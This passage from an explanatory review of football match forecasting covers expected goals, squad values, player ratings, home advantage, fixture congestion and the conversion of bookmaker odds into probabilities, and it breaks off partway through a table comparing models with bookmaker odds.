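Suppose every team scores from a quarter of its chances. A team that has had 20 chances should expect 5 goals from its next 20, even if it scored 8 from the first 20. Predicting the next total from the number of chances gives a typical error of 1.9 goals, which comes from luck in the next 20. Using the goals already scored instead raises the typical error to 2.7, because luck in the first 20 also adds to the error.

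This argument, from *Optimizing the Prediction Process* (Heuer and Rubner, 2014), works only if teams convert chances at similar rates. In the Bundesliga, conversion rates over one season range from about 15% to 35%, but most of that spread is luck. With luck removed, the paper estimates a variance of 0.0002, which means teams' true rates have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points. *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast* (Heuer, 2020) again put the rate at about 25% for nearly every team.

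Chances therefore predict goals better than goals do. Over 16 Bundesliga seasons, a team's goal difference in the second half had a correlation of 0.65 with its first-half difference in chances, and 0.56 with its first-half goal difference. After 17 matches, the typical error in a team's estimated strength was 0.22 goals per match with chances and 0.30 with goals. The table sets the share of the variation in chances that reflects strength beside the earlier figures for goal difference:

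| Matches played | Goal difference | Difference in chances |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 50% |
| 10 | 42% | 66% |
| 17 | 55% | 77% |
| 34 | 71% | 87% |

A team's chances over five matches predict its later results about as well as its goals over 14 matches. Journalists at the sports magazine *kicker* decided what counted as a chance, and the score may have influenced them. Heuer and Rubner reply that the counts would not predict later results so well if they were mostly opinion.

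### How expected goals work

Shot counts treat a tap-in and a 30-metre effort alike. An expected goals (xG) model instead gives each shot a probability of scoring, estimated from thousands of earlier shots. Mead, O'Hare and McMenemy (2023) list the usual inputs in *Expected goals in football*: the distance and angle to the goal, the part of the body used, and whether the shot came from open play, a counter-attack, a free kick or a penalty. A logistic regression or a set of boosted trees then calculates the probability from these inputs.

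Suppose the home team has six shots, with scoring chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The away team has two, with chances of 0.3 and 0.1. The home team's xG is 1.2 and the away team's is 0.4, but the away team scores from its better shot and wins 1–0. If the shots are independent, the home team would win such a match 60% of the time, draw 30% and lose 10%. A rating based on xG, unlike Elo, would score the home team's performance higher.

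Even a good xG model leaves most of the uncertainty about whether a single shot will go in. If one shot in ten is scored, giving every shot a 10% chance results in a log loss of about 0.325, and the best model that Mead and colleagues fitted reached 0.282. They found the shooter's transfer value to be one of the more important inputs. But in *What If They Took the Shot?* (2025), adding estimates of each player's finishing ability to a model reduced log loss by only 0.0001 (95% interval 0.00001 to 0.0002). That agrees with the small differences in conversion between teams.

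### Explaining a result and forecasting the next one

The scoring chances in a match explain its result well, but nobody knows them before kickoff. A forecaster has to predict them from earlier matches, and this loses much of the information.

*Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (Wheatcroft, 2020) measured this loss with ratings for shots and corners. Each team has an attack rating and a defence rating for home matches, and another pair for away matches. If the home team usually takes 14 shots at home and its opponent usually allows 12 away, the prediction is the average, 13. The method does the same for the away team, and an ordered logit model converts the difference between the two predictions into result probabilities.

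His data covered about 50,000 matches from 22 European leagues, leaving out the first and last six matches of the home team's season. He compared models by AIC, the measure of fit used earlier for goal models. Dividing the AIC differences by twice the number of matches gives the approximate improvement in log loss over fixed probabilities:

| Information in the model | Improvement in log loss |
|---|---|
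| The match's own shots on target, shots off target and corners | 0.117 |
| The same three statistics, predicted from past matches | 0.043 |
| Goals, predicted from past matches | 0.043 |
| All four predictions | 0.050 |
| Bookmaker odds | 0.056 |
| Odds and predicted shots and corners | 0.058 |

Predicted shots and corners retain little more than a third of the value of the real ones. They are about as useful as predicted goals, and adding them to predicted goals improves log loss by another 0.006. This is one of the larger gains from adding any feature to a goal-based rating, and with so many matches it is very unlikely to be luck. However, the goal ratings here were simple, and shots might add less to a better rating.

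Of Wheatcroft's four predictors, predicted goals were the best single one when the model did not include the odds. When the odds were included, predicted goals added nothing, while shots and corners added 0.0013. Wheatcroft's description of predicted goals as a relatively poor predictor therefore applies only to models that include the odds.

A statistic can help forecast matches even if it explains little about their results, as shots off target show. On its own, the actual difference in shots off target explained almost nothing about the result of a match, perhaps because teams that fall behind shoot more. But the predicted difference improved log loss by 0.026, since a team that regularly takes more shots than its opponents is usually a good team.

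### Is xG better than goals as a feature?

*AI in Bundesliga match analysis* (Forcher, Forcher and colleagues, 2025) compared both uses of xG on recent Bundesliga seasons. One forecast simulated each match from its own shots. The others used boosted trees with data from each team's last three matches, the venue, league position and points. The study also tested expected possession value (EPV), the chance of scoring within the next ten seconds, which credits attacks that end without a shot.

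| Forecast | RPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The match's own xG | 0.148 | 65.6% |
| EPV from the last three matches | 0.194 | 58.3% |
| xG from the last three matches | 0.197 | 53.7% |
| Elo | 0.202 | 55.3% |

The gap between the first row and the others is large and agrees with Wheatcroft's. The order of the other three means little, because the test had no more than about 150 matches and the difference between two such forecasts could easily have a standard error of 0.006. The test matches were also unusually easy to predict. Simulating from a match's own xG, which needs no fitting to results, scored 0.148 on them but 0.164 on all the matches.

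The comparison also put Elo at a disadvantage. Every club started with the same rating in 2022, so the ratings did not reflect earlier seasons, while the trees could use the current league table. Because Forcher and colleagues chose the test matches at random, the trees' training data also included matches played after some of the test matches.

Mead and colleagues compared xG with goals more directly, using Europe's five biggest leagues in 2017–18. They averaged each statistic over six matches and calculated its correlation with the team's goals per match over the next six:

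| Average over six matches | Correlation with later goals | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 0.456 | 21% |
| Goals | 0.470 | 22% |
| xG from the data company StatsBomb | 0.502 | 25% |
| Their own xG | 0.574 | 33% |

Their own xG is partly a team rating, because its inputs include the club's Elo rating and average transfer spending. StatsBomb's figure is a better guide to what xG adds, and it has only a small advantage over goals. They also reported forecasts of the next result for each league, but the figures for England and Spain are identical, as are those for Germany and Italy, so at least some must be wrong.

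Neither study tested whether xG improves a forecast that already has a good long-run rating. The closest evidence comes from the adaptive Glicko-2 model described earlier, in which match statistics improved RPS by about 0.0005 over 1,140 Premier League matches. The benefit of xG should be largest when a team has played few matches, such as in autumn or after promotion, because goals from so few matches are a poor measure of its strength.

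Modelling shots doesn't by itself add information about the teams. Mendes-Neves, Baghoussi and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches through Distributions*, predicted the number and quality of each team's shots, then simulated the match shot by shot. The forecasts had an RPS of 0.201, but the only inputs were the two teams' Elo ratings, so the model used no other information about them.

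### Squad value

Squad value reflects a new signing as soon as the transfer goes through, while results and shots reflect it only after the player has appeared in some matches. The values usually come from Transfermarkt, a website that estimates players' market values based on its users' opinions. Forecasters add up the values of a club's players and take the logarithm, so that doubling a squad's value counts the same for a rich club as for a poor one.

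League evidence comes from Heuer and Rubner, who added one kind of information at a time to a Bundesliga model. The table shows its log loss over the five seasons from 2002–03 to 2006–07, about 1,530 matches:

| Information in the model | First ten rounds | Whole season |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 1.073 | 1.057 |
| Adding this season's matches | 1.054 | 1.013 |
| Adding last season's matches | 1.027 | 1.004 |
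| Adding squad value | 1.019 | 1.000 |

Squad value improved log loss by 0.008 in the first ten rounds and 0.004 over the whole season. The larger early gain makes sense because squad values already include the summer's transfers when there are still few new results. But Heuer and Rubner gave no standard error for these gains, and they estimated the model's weights from all the other seasons, including later ones.

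At the halfway point of 2007–08, adding squad value to the model changed no team's predicted goal difference for the rest of the season by more than three goals. Wolfsburg's prediction rose from −5 to −2, but their actual goal difference in the second half was +12.

### Elo against Transfermarkt in European cups

In September 2026, Csurilla and Csató published the most careful comparison of Elo ratings and squad values. It covers 1,394 Champions League and Europa League matches from 2020–21 to 2024–25, with the 600 matches from the last two seasons used for testing. For each season, they used Elo ratings from 1 September and squad values from the season before, and kept both fixed throughout.

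| Forecast | RPS | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past result frequencies | 0.2307 | 1.029 | 51.0% |
| Elo | 0.1973 | 0.932 | 55.8% |
| Squad value | 0.1953 | 0.928 | 57.7% |
| One model with both | 0.1954 | 0.926 | 56.0% |
| Average of the two forecasts | 0.1943 | 0.923 | 56.8% |

By the standard errors given earlier, only the two combined forecasts were significantly better than Elo, and neither clearly beat squad value. The average improved on squad value by 0.0010, with a standard error of 0.0015. The best method changed from one season to the next.

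Combining Elo ratings with squad value brings only a small gain because the two contain much of the same information. Across matches, the difference in Elo and the difference in log squad value had a correlation of 0.88. Rich clubs buy good players, which raises their squad value, and win matches, which raises their Elo rating.

The test used squad values from the previous season, so it left out their main advantage, which is that they can reflect the summer's transfers. Suppose a club with a squad worth €300 million sells a €60 million striker and doesn't replace him. Csurilla and Csató's coefficients imply that the fall in value would lower its chance of winning an otherwise even home match by nearly 4 percentage points in the model with squad value alone, and by about 1.5 points in the model with both. Neither forecast would change if it used the previous season's values.

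Squad value will probably add less to a good rating in leagues than it did in the cup forecasts. Those forecasts had to compare clubs from different countries, which plain Elo does badly, and they used Elo ratings that were up to nine months old. A league forecaster can update the ratings every week, and the clubs all play one another. Up-to-date squad values could still help in August and September, as the Bundesliga figures suggest, and perhaps with promoted clubs.

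### Player ratings and line-ups

Squad value counts every player, including those who are injured or on the bench. With player ratings, a forecaster can instead add up the ratings of only the players who will start. The most common kind is the plus-minus rating, which estimates how much a team's goal difference improves when a given player is on the pitch.

*The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator* (2021) describes the method, which divides each match into segments, starting a new one at every substitution or red card. It then finds the player ratings for which the home players' total minus the away players' total comes closest to the goal difference in each segment. To forecast a match, it adds up the ratings of each starting line-up, includes home advantage and uses an ordered logit model to convert the difference into the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win.

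The individual contributions of teammates who nearly always play together are hard to separate. *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) explains one remedy, which is to assume that a player is probably about as good as his most frequent teammates. Another is to replace goals with xG, as *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) does, because goals are rare within a short segment.

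Arntzen and Hvattum (2021) compared plus-minus ratings of the starting line-ups with Elo ratings. According to Csurilla and Csató, the two did about equally well separately, and a model using both forecast better than either. Line-ups therefore add useful information to a team rating, though part of the gain may come from combining two different estimates of strength, as it did with Glicko and recent goals.

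Other tests are less informative. *Augmenting Adjusted Plus-Minus in Soccer with FIFA Ratings* (2018) used the FIFA video game's preseason player ratings. Over three Premier League seasons, these ratings predicted matches better than a model with no information about the teams, but almost any measure of quality would do that. *Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus Models for Evaluating and Scouting Football (Soccer) Players* (2024) compared several player ratings on just 100 matches, too few to tell similar methods apart.

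Line-ups are of limited use in forecasting because clubs usually announce them about an hour before kickoff. A test that uses the actual line-ups therefore measures the accuracy of forecasts made in that last hour. Anyone forecasting a day earlier has to guess who will play, and bookmakers can also use the line-ups once they are public.

### Injuries

Injury news often comes out before the line-up, but the effect of one absence is usually small and hard to measure. In the earlier example, the home team's scoring rate was 1.6 and the away team's was 1.1. If the home team lost a striker whose plus-minus rating was 0.10 goals per match higher than his replacement's, its scoring rate would fall to 1.5 and its chance of winning would fall from 49.0% to 46.4%. The forecast would change much more only if the team lost an exceptional player or several players at once.

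*The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator* assumes that each player has a 10% chance of being unavailable. If absences are independent, a team has all eleven first-choice players in only 31% of matches. Because a team's past results already include a typical number of absences, its rating needs correcting only when more or better players than usual are missing.

Fischer and Heuer (2024), in *Match predictions in soccer*, treat player absences as part of the randomness of a match because, they argue, the effect of absences can hardly be quantified. That seems too pessimistic, given the results of Arntzen and Hvattum. But good evidence on injuries alone would require records, over many thousands of matches, of who was unavailable and what forecasters knew at the time.

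### Text and sentiment

Social media posts can contain injury news and fans' opinions of the two teams, and people keep posting until kickoff. *Hybrid Models for Predicting Premier League Match Outcomes* (Nascimento, 2025) tested whether tweets from before each match improve a forecast, using the 380 matches of the 2024–25 season as the test set.

| Information | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
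| Tweets | 1.031 | 47.9% |
| Match statistics | 0.907 | 58.2% |
| Both | 0.895 | 59.7% |

The tweets contained some information, since forecasts based on them had a lower log loss than the 1.078 that a forecast from that season's actual result frequencies would have had. They may only show which team people expected to win. Adding them to the statistics improved log loss by 0.011 and gave six more correct picks, a difference that could be luck.

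The scores also look too good. The basic Glicko-2 model described earlier had a log loss of 0.9985 on three Premier League seasons, and a simple statistical model is unlikely to beat it by 0.09. Nascimento reports an RPS of 0.117 for the combined model. Even if the formula divided by three instead of the usual two, the corrected figure would be 0.176, still remarkably low for this league. An error in the data or a leak of later information could explain both scores, so they are weak evidence that sentiment adds anything to a rating.

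Language models are another way to use text, but the World Cup tests couldn't separate the value of team news from the value of the odds. A better test would give a model dated news reports without odds and check whether it forecasts better than a rating over a full league season.

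## Home advantage, travel and rest time

The venue has a large and well-measured effect on match results. The effect of rest time is much smaller and hard to separate from that of team strength.

### How large home advantage is

One way to measure home advantage is to subtract the away team's average points from the home team's. A home win counts as +3, an away win as −3 and a draw as 0, so the answer is three times the gap between the shares of home and away wins. Shelopugin and Sirotkin calculated it for domestic leagues around the world. The win rates in this table convert their figures, assuming 26% draws:

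| Season starting in | Home team's lead, points per match | Home wins | Away wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | about 0.65 | 47.8% | 26.2% |
| 2018 | 0.49 | 45.2% | 28.8% |
| 2020 | 0.36 | 43.0% | 31.0% |
| 2025 | 0.39 | 43.5% | 30.5% |

Home advantage had already fallen by a quarter before the pandemic emptied the stadiums, and it has recovered only slightly since.

Home advantage is still one of the most useful things to know about a match. When Shelopugin and Sirotkin removed it from their Glicko model, log loss rose by 0.0097, more than four times the rise from removing any other component. The rise was larger in international club matches (0.0189) than in domestic matches (0.0094), perhaps because visitors travel farther and know the stadiums less well.

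Ignoring home advantage worsens a forecast's RPS by an amount that grows with the square of the advantage. If a forecast were right on average except that it gave home and away wins the same probability, its RPS would be 0.0117 worse with home advantage at its early-2000s level, but only 0.0042 worse at the 2025 level.

An outdated home term also makes forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who still assumed a lead of 0.65 points in 2025 would overstate the chance of a home win by about 4 percentage points and worsen RPS by 0.0019, which is most of the improvement Tsokos and colleagues gained by adding season records to their estimates of team strength. Shelopugin and Sirotkin reduce the problem by giving older matches less weight when they estimate the home term, halving the weight about every 3.4 seasons.

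Home advantage also varies by league. With the rating model's Premier League settings, two equal teams at a neutral ground each win 36.5% of the time. If one plays at home, it wins 44.4% and loses 29.0%, as if its rating were about 74 points higher. In the median top division, the home team in an even match wins about 1.6 times as often as the away team, compared with about seven times as often in Nigeria's top division.

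Separate home terms for each club are harder to justify. Over one season, the gap between a club's points per match at home and away has a standard error of about 0.42, as large as the average home advantage. Shelopugin and Sirotkin warn that club-specific terms usually overfit. In their tests, separate terms for each national team did not improve forecasts of later matches.

### What empty stadiums showed

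Visiting teams normally face a hostile crowd and an unfamiliar ground at the same time, so ordinary matches can't show how much each matters. During the pandemic, teams still travelled but often played without spectators. Shelopugin and Sirotkin used this to split home advantage into a crowd part and a travel part, which they apply as follows:

| Match | Crowd part | Travel part |
|---|---|---|
| Normal home match | full | full |
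| Limited number of spectators | half | full |
| No spectators | none | full |
| Home team at a different stadium | half | none |
| Neutral ground | none | none |

The crowd accounts for about 46% of home advantage on average. In an even match with average settings, removing the spectators lowers the home team's chance of winning from 44% to 40% and raises the visitor's from 28% to 32%. The split is rough for any single league because the data contain only about 85 matches without spectators per league. The rest of home advantage, loosely called "travel", includes everything that remains without a crowd, such as knowing the pitch and sleeping at home.

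The worldwide fall to 0.36 points in 2020 probably understates the effect of empty stadiums, because the match notes mark only 21,549 club matches as having no spectators, fewer than half of one season's matches in these data. In the top divisions of England, Spain, Germany, Italy and France, which played almost the whole season without crowds, the home team's lead fell to 0.15 points. With about 1,800 matches, the 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.27, so some home advantage probably remained.

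Early studies disagreed about whether home advantage disappeared when matches were played without crowds. *Bookmakers' mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga* (2020) says the first results unanimously showed that it did. *Does home advantage without crowd exist in American football?* (2021) cites a German study that found more home defeats than home wins, but also studies of Portugal and the main European leagues that found no significant drop in home advantage.

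Small samples alone could produce this disagreement. The Bundesliga had only about 80 matches left when it restarted in 2020, which gives the home team's points lead a standard error of 0.29. A true lead of 0.3 could easily be measured as zero or as the normal level. The choice of model matters too. *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) tested models on simulated seasons with a known home advantage, and the average error from linear regression was about six times that from a bivariate Poisson model.

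### Referees and the crowd

Crowds may help the home team partly by influencing the referee. *Let's meet as usual* (Goller and Krumer, 2020) describes several studies of this. In one, a laboratory experiment, crowd noise affected whether referees gave the home team a yellow card. In another, referees in Italy's Serie A favoured the home team more in matches with spectators than in matches without.

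Another Italian study looked at matches between clubs that share a stadium, so neither team had to travel and both knew the pitch. The nominal away team still received significantly more cards. The main remaining difference was the crowd, since most spectators support the club listed as the home team.

These studies are good evidence that crowds affect referees' decisions, but they don't show how many results change. Video assistant referees (VAR), who review important decisions on screen, should reduce any such bias. The top European leagues introduced them between 2017 and 2020, when home advantage was falling. VAR can't be the main explanation for that decline, though, because Shelopugin and Sirotkin found the same decline in second divisions, most of which don't use it.

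### Distance

*Statistical influence of travelling distance on home advantage over 57 years* (Beckmann, 2021) analysed 17,376 Bundesliga matches and found a clear home advantage even when the travelling distance was negligible (p < 0.01). This suggests that tiring journeys do not cause most of home advantage, since it would otherwise nearly vanish in local matches.

*Forced to Play Too Many Matches?* (Cabras, Delogu and Tena, 2021) summarises similar findings on travel distance. An early English study found about the same home advantage whether visitors travelled more or less than 200 miles. Later studies in several sports found that distance adds a little to home advantage, with each extra kilometre mattering less than the one before. Asimakopoulos and Goddard's use of the logarithm of distance is consistent with this diminishing effect.

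### Ways to measure rest

Suppose two teams meet on a Saturday. The home team last played on Wednesday and has had three days of rest, while the away team last played the previous Saturday and has had seven. A model can use these two numbers or their difference, −4 days. It can also use a yes-or-no feature for congestion, meaning that a team has played very recently.

The difference between two teams' feature values does not capture anything they share, including tiredness. If both were tired, their chances of winning could stay balanced while the match produced fewer goals and a draw became more likely.

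Studies define congestion differently. Cabras and colleagues use a limit of three days. *The Effect of Fixture Congestion on Performance During Professional Male Soccer Match-Play* (2021) defines it as less than 96 hours of recovery between matches, while Stüttgen (2025), in *The Impact of Scheduling and Match Congestion on Team Performance*, defines it as two matches within four days. A team that plays at 3 p.m. on Saturday and 8 p.m. on Wednesday may therefore count as congested in one study but not in another. Whole days are also a coarse measure of rest. If a team plays at 8 p.m. on Wednesday, a Saturday kickoff at 12.30 p.m. comes about 64 hours later and one at 8 p.m. comes 72 hours later, but both count as three days.

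### Why short rest can look harmless

Clubs qualify for European competitions by finishing near the top of their league, so the teams with the least rest are often the strongest. UEFA's *Study* cites a six-season comparison by the CIES Football Observatory, a Swiss research group, in which clubs in European competitions took about 1.74 points per league match. An average team takes about 1.37. A model fitted to such data without a good measure of team strength could estimate that short rest improves results.

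This mistake can occur even when a model includes a rating, which probably explains why upcoming European matches seemed to help teams in Heino and Sillanpää's forecasts. Cabras and colleagues included a separate feature for whether a club was in the Champions League that season and estimated that an upcoming match had a slightly negative effect.

Leagues don't assign match days at random. Television companies want attractive matches at particular times, and a good cup run forces a club to postpone league matches. Goller and Krumer used squad values to compare the opponents that weaker home teams faced on the usual match days and on other days. The opponent's squad value was 0.23 standard deviations above the league average on the usual days and 0.51 above on other days. In France, the figures were 0.30 and 1.13.

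Rotation makes it harder to measure how fatigue affects a given group of players. A coach may rest the best players in the league match after a European one. If the team then loses, tired players or weaker replacements could be the reason. A forecaster who doesn't know the line-up needs to estimate the combined effect of both.

International tournaments avoid some of these problems because teams play in only one competition and organisers set the schedule in advance. In *Fatigue and Team Performance in Soccer*, Scoppa (2015) related points and goals to days of rest at every World Cup from 1930 to 2010 and every European Championship from 1960 to 2012, controlling for team quality. Cabras and colleagues report that he found no effect of rest days, although fatigue seems to have mattered more before 1990. The sample of about 1,000 matches may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

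### Midweek league matches

Krumer and Lechner (2018), in *Midweek Effect on Soccer Performance*, analysed 2,013 Bundesliga matches from 2007–08 to 2016–17. They compared midweek matches with similar weekend ones and found that home advantage disappeared in midweek.

Goller and Krumer extended the comparison to 10,142 matches in four countries. They excluded postponed matches, matches just before or after European ones, and matches in which a club had already won the title or been relegated. They then compared matches on each league's three most common days of the week with matches on the other four. The table shows home advantage calculated from their unadjusted averages, with equal weight given to matches hosted by the stronger and the weaker team.

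| League | Lead on usual days, points | Lead on other days, points | Matches on other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.60 | 0.21 | 203 |
| Spain | 0.68 | 0.58 | 421 |
| England | 0.56 | 0.41 | 343 |
| Germany | 0.49 | 0.04 | 165 |
| All four | 0.59 | 0.38 | 1,132 |

Home advantage was lower on the other days in every league. The combined drop of 0.20 points has a standard error of about 0.08, so it is probably real. In Germany, home advantage on those days was close to zero, as Krumer and Lechner found in the same seasons. But with 165 matches, the standard error is about 0.2, so home advantage may have shrunk there without disappearing.

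Most of the drop came from matches in which the weaker team was at home. After adjusting for differences between the matches, Goller and Krumer estimated that these teams did worse relative to their opponents, with the difference ranging from 0.42 points per match in England to 0.63 in Germany. They suggest smaller crowds as a cause, but in the unadjusted English data the weaker teams' stadiums were about 91% full on both kinds of day, so attendance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

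This is weak evidence about rest, because in a full midweek round both teams have usually played at the weekend and neither has much of an advantage in recovery time. A forecaster could still use a smaller home-advantage term on unusual days. If the 0.20-point drop is right, that would improve RPS by about 0.001 in those matches and 0.0001 over a season.

### League matches around European ones

Cabras and colleagues studied 67,802 matches from 11 European leagues. They trained a neural network to predict results from the clubs' records over the previous three seasons, their points in the current season, the month and other scheduled matches. To estimate the effect of a Champions League match within three days, they changed only that feature and compared the network's two forecasts.

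An upcoming Champions League match lowered a home team's chance of winning its league match by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. A recent Champions League match lowered that chance by about 1 percentage point and raised the chance of losing by about 2. The reported effect of a recent Champions League match was larger for away teams, whose chance of winning fell by 5 percentage points and chance of drawing rose by 5.

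The away result is uncertain because the paper's table contradicts its text. As labelled, the table shows away teams losing less often after a Champions League match, the opposite of what the text describes, so the labels may be swapped. The relevant sample is also small. Only about 500 away teams had played in the Champions League in the previous three days, and a simple win rate over 500 matches has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

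They also conclude that stronger clubs suffer less, which is plausible because these clubs have better substitutes, but the evidence is thin. After a Champions League match, the chance of a home defeat rose by 3 percentage points for weaker clubs and 2 for stronger ones, with standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0. Their table by current points has exactly the same numbers as the one by past strength, which looks like an error.

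Other studies found little or no effect. *Consequences of a congested soccer calendar on team performance* reports no significant effect of midweek Champions League matches in Spain. The CIES comparison found similar league results whether or not a club had a European match within five days, but it did not control for opponents or venue.

Stüttgen studied attack and defence separately over five Bundesliga seasons. Teams with congested schedules had a weaker attack on average, but at home their defence improved. In Spain and England, he found similar effects on defence and none on attack. The effects varied a lot between teams and seasons.

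A weaker attack and a stronger defence could reduce the number of goals while leaving the balance between the teams almost the same. In the earlier match with scoring rates of 1.6 and 1.1, lowering both rates by an illustrative 10% raises the chance of a draw from 24.9% to 26.6%. A study of points alone could therefore miss an effect of congestion.

Whether a season in European competition affects a club's results is a separate question from whether a match in the previous few days does. Keele University describes a 16-season study of England and Spain in which clubs in the Europa League, the second-tier European competition, did better domestically than clubs that had just missed qualifying. Extra money and experience could explain this, or the qualifiers may already have been slightly better clubs. Cabras and colleagues cite a study designed to compare clubs on either side of the qualifying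 line more fairly, which found a benefit only outside Europe's five biggest leagues.

### Injuries are not results

Short rest has a clearer link with injuries. In *Who is who*, Ricou and Mahony (2026) used 296,029 appearances from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They counted an injury as confirmed if a player went off injured and then had a recorded absence within a week.

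Researchers compared each player's starts after a gap of two to three days with that player's starts after a gap of six to seven days in the same season. The rate of confirmed injuries was 1.40 times as high after the shorter gap (95% interval 1.23 to 1.59). Comparing different players can hide such effects, because coaches give the most matches to players who stay fit. As a check, the researchers simulated seasons in which recent matches had no effect on injuries, and the same comparison gave a ratio of 1.04.

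For whole teams, the rate was 1.19 times as high after the shorter gap (1.03 to 1.36). This comparison includes the effect of rotation, so it is closer to what a forecaster needs.

Even this increase has little direct effect on a single match. About one start in 31 ended with an injury substitution, and 39% of those injuries were confirmed, so each team had roughly 0.14 confirmed injuries per match. A 19% increase adds one confirmed injury per team about every 38 matches. The absences may matter more in later weeks, but by then the forecaster can see them in the team news.

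Running distance is an even less direct guide to results. Players may cover less ground because they are tired, their team is defending a lead, or the opponent has also slowed down. If the coach brings in fresh players, the team may run as far as usual but play worse.

### Does rest improve a forecast?

No published test has shown that adding rest time clearly improves forecasts of later league matches once the model includes team strength and venue. The tests by Tsokos and colleagues and by Heino and Sillanpää, described earlier, showed no clear gain.

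*A general framework to quantify the event importance in multi-event contests* (2022) applied a selection procedure to many possible features for matches in seven European leagues, including the days since the last match and the days until the next one. The procedure kept neither of these, but it kept the day of the week and several measures of recent points. Such a procedure can drop a feature with a small real effect, so this result doesn't prove that rest is irrelevant.

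Shelopugin and Sirotkin don't report how much rest time contributes to the accuracy of their boosted trees, so that accuracy isn't evidence that rest time improves forecasts.

Cabras and colleagues' estimates suggest that accounting for recent Champions League matches would improve forecasts very little. If the estimates are exactly right, adding these effects to a model that ignores the Champions League would improve RPS by about 0.0003 in matches where the home team had just played in it, and by about 0.0013 where the away team had. Such matches made up only 1.5% of their data, so the average improvement across all matches would be about 0.00001, even smaller than the gain from the Dixon–Coles correction.

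## Bookmaker odds as a benchmark, and whether models beat them

Bookmakers can take account of rest, injuries, line-ups and anything else they learn before kickoff. Their odds on a home win, a draw and an away win combine all of this information, which makes them the toughest benchmark for a model. But odds are prices, so a researcher has to convert them into probabilities before comparing them with a model's forecasts.

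### Converting odds into probabilities

If a bookmaker offers odds of 4.37 on a Leeds home win, 4.30 on a draw and 1.74 on a Liverpool win, the inverses are 0.229, 0.233 and 0.575. They add up to 1.036, so the bookmaker's margin is 3.6%. The simplest conversion to probabilities divides each inverse by 1.036, which gives Leeds 22.1%, the draw 22.4% and Liverpool 55.5%.

Simple scaling assumes that a bet on any of the three results loses the same share of the stake on average, here 3.5%. In practice, bets on outsiders usually lose a larger share than bets on favourites, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. Because the odds on outsiders are lower than their real chances justify, simple scaling overestimates the chances of unlikely results and underestimates those of likely ones.

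The economist Hyun Song Shin explained the bias with a model in which some bettors have inside information. An insider who backs a winning outsider costs the bookmaker a lot, so the bookmaker shortens the odds on outsiders as protection. If π is the inverse of the odds on a result and Π is the sum of the three inverses, Shin's probability for that result is:

- p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)π²/Π) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

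Here z is the share of insider betting, set so that the three probabilities add up to 1. For Leeds against Liverpool, z is 0.018, close to the median of 0.017 that Pitcan found across 17,479 sets of Serie A odds.

The power method raises each inverse to the same power, which also shrinks small numbers proportionally more than large ones. In the example, a power of 1.037 makes the total 1.

Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) proposed two further conversions in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*. One subtracts an amount proportional to √(1 − π) from each inverse, so the subtraction is larger for outsiders than for favourites. It assumes that bookmakers want to be equally confident of a profit whatever the result. The table shows the probabilities that each of the four methods gives for the example, and how much an average bet would lose if those probabilities were right.

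| Method | Leeds | Draw | Liverpool | Loss on a Leeds bet | Loss on a Liverpool bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaling | 22.1% | 22.4% | 55.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Shin | 21.8% | 22.2% | 56.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Power | 21.7% | 22.0% | 56.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Subtraction | 21.6% | 21.9% | 56.5% | 5.8% | 1.7% |

Goto and colleagues tested the conversions on 90,014 matches from 2012 to 2024, using odds from five bookmakers. Subtraction had a lower log loss than simple scaling for all five, by between 0.0002 and 0.0013. It was better than the power method for three bookmakers and worse for two, but the two methods never differed by more than 0.0001. Correcting for the bias is therefore worthwhile, but the choice between subtraction and the power method hardly matters.

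The other new conversion estimates the size of the bias from past results. It raises the inverse odds to a fitted power and then scales them to add up to 1. A power of 1 would mean no bias, and the fitted values ranged from 1.06 for Pinnacle to 1.15 for Interwetten. With Bet365's value of 1.08, Liverpool's chance in the example would be 57.3%.

The methods that correct the bias tended to forecast too few draws, while simple scaling gave about the right number. The corrections treat draws like any other unlikely result, but Goto and colleagues suggest that the bias is weaker for draws and propose fitting a separate power for them.

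No conversion can guarantee the true probabilities, because bookmakers may also move their odds to suit demand. *Integrity at Stake* (2026) describes how they try to balance the bets on each side to secure a profit. If fans back a popular club whatever the odds, its odds can be too low even after the margin is removed. But according to Hubáček, the economist Steven Levitt studied American football and concluded that bookmakers earned more by out-forecasting their customers than by balancing bets.

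### Why closing odds are hard to beat

Bookmakers adjust their opening odds as news comes out and bets come in, so closing odds can reflect a late injury or an unexpected line-up. Hubáček cites a review of horse racing and team sports which found that closing odds predicted results better than opening odds.

On a betting exchange such as Betfair, customers bet against one another and the exchange takes a commission from the winnings. Hubáček describes a study of five European leagues over three seasons in which exchange prices forecast match results better than a bookmaker's odds.

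Economists call a market efficient if its prices already reflect the available information, so that no one can steadily profit from that information. *Machine Learning in Football Betting* (Allerød and Bargisen, 2025) applies the three usual levels of efficiency to odds. In the weak form, odds reflect all past odds. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, such as announced injuries. In the strong form, they also reflect private information, such as an injury a club has kept secret.

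A model that uses only past results relies on information anyone can download. If it beat the closing odds, bettors would be overlooking free information that could make them money. Bookmakers and professional bettors can also use detailed match statistics, squad changes and video.

The timing of the odds affects how fair a comparison is. A forecast made on Friday is made without Saturday's line-ups, which the closing odds reflect. Friday's odds are a fairer benchmark for that forecast, but beating them is weaker evidence that the model could beat the market than beating the closing odds.

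### How far models fall short

The table shows how much worse three models scored than bookmaker odds on later matches. Pitcan tested the first two, and the third comes from *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*.

| Model | Matches | RPS | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon–Coles, Serie A, 2019–26 | 2,660 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
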